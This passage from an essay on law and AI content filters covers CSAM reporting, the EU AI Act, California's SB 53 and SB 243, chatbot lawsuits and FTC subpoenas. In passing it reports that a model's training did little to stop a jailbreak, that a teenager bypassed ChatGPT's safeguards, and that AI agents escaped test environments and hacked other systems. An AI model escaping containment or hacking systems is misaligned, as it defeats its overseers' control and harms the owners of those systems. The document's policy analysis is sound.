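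The law is a weaker explanation for blocking written material. The US definition covers only visual depictions, so a story falls outside it, though obscenity law may still apply. Canada's definition includes some written material, and a company that serves many countries has reason to apply the strictest rule everywhere. Google would probably block such stories anyway, for moral reasons and to protect its reputation.

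A developer that hosts other people's messages or pictures may have its own duty to report child sexual abuse material (CSAM). If Gemini rejects an upload as PROHIBITED_CONTENT, the developer can't be sure that it was CSAM, because the code has other possible meanings. But if a moderator recognises the picture as CSAM, the developer shouldn't assume that Google's report, if there is one, fulfils the developer's own duty.

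### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for companies that make general-purpose models and businesses that build on them. The strictest rules for model makers apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, the maker of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

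Article 55 doesn't require classifiers. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can use to show compliance, lists filtering inputs and outputs as one possible safeguard among others, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and releasing it in stages. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all signed the code, which commits them to safeguards that suit the risk and can withstand attacks such as jailbreaks.

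A company could in principle meet that standard without a classifier, but it would need good evidence that its other safeguards were enough. OpenAI would have struggled to provide that evidence for GPT-5.6 Sol, because in OpenAI's own hacking test the model's training alone did almost nothing to stop the jailbreak.

The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. Insults and ordinary sexual content aren't among them, so the code gives Google little reason to turn on Gemini's adjustable filters.

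These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not use its main powers to enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026).

The first reported cases concern containment rather than filters. After Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, the Commission reportedly asked the companies how they contain and test their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that formal investigations could begin that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing.

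Businesses that build on a model will have their own duties under EU law if they use it for a high-risk purpose such as screening job applicants. The EU has postponed those duties until at least December 2027.

### What California adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of a single incident contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

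SB 53 doesn't require classifiers either, but if a company promises in its published framework to run a biology classifier and then doesn't, the attorney general can sue it. The company may change the framework, but it has to publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

Another California law, SB 243, requires the operator of a companion chatbot, who may be a developer using someone else's model, to have a procedure to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. People injured by a violation can sue. A developer covered by this law could still leave Gemini's dangerous content filter off, but would need another way to prevent such content.

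### Lawsuits and investigations

The most relevant case on moderation scores is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide filed in California in August 2025. They allege that OpenAI's own moderation system flagged 377 of his messages to ChatGPT for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that OpenAI never ended the conversations. If so, the classifier worked and the failure was in how OpenAI used its scores. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had bypassed its safeguards, in breach of its terms. The court had not ruled on the claims by then.

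*Garcia v. Character Technologies* dealt partly with who is responsible when one company supplies technology for another's chatbot. A mother sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, alleging that Character.AI's chatbots lacked adequate protection for children. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed, including one against Google as a component maker. The mother had alleged that Google played a substantial part in building the product, so the ruling doesn't mean that every model provider is liable for its customers' chatbots. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial.

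A Canadian tribunal decided a smaller case against the business that ran the chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said, but the tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the FTC asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The subpoenas don't establish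 that either company broke the law.

The FTC is relying on its general power to act against unfair or deceptive practices. In a deception case, it would compare a company's promises with its conduct, so a provider that advertises strong safeguards takes a risk that a provider offering an optional filter may avoid. The FTC has also used its unfairness power against a business that bought its AI from others. In 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition without reasonable safeguards, such as testing its accuracy. Rite Aid settled and accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance.

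### Who should decide?

One common approach in accident law, developed by Guido Calabresi in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), puts responsibility on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. For ordinary offensive content, that is often the developer, who knows the audience. For weapons, it is the provider, which, unlike a small developer, can test the model with specialists and look for patterns across many customers.

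This approach gives a less clear answer for a hobbyist who doesn't know the filters exist. The hobbyist could prevent some harm by adding a few lines of code, but only after learning about the risk. Google can reach every such developer at once, either by turning the filters on by default or by asking developers to choose a level when they create an account. A moderation company could then select Off in a few seconds, and the hobbyist would at least know there was a choice.

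Google can fairly reply that a filter on by default also does damage, since many developers would leave it on and wrongly block their users. It can add that developers choose their audience and earn the money from their applications. These are good reasons to give developers the final say, but weaker reasons to make them responsible for a choice that Google has given them little information to make. A large company can test each blocking level itself, but a hobbyist probably won't.
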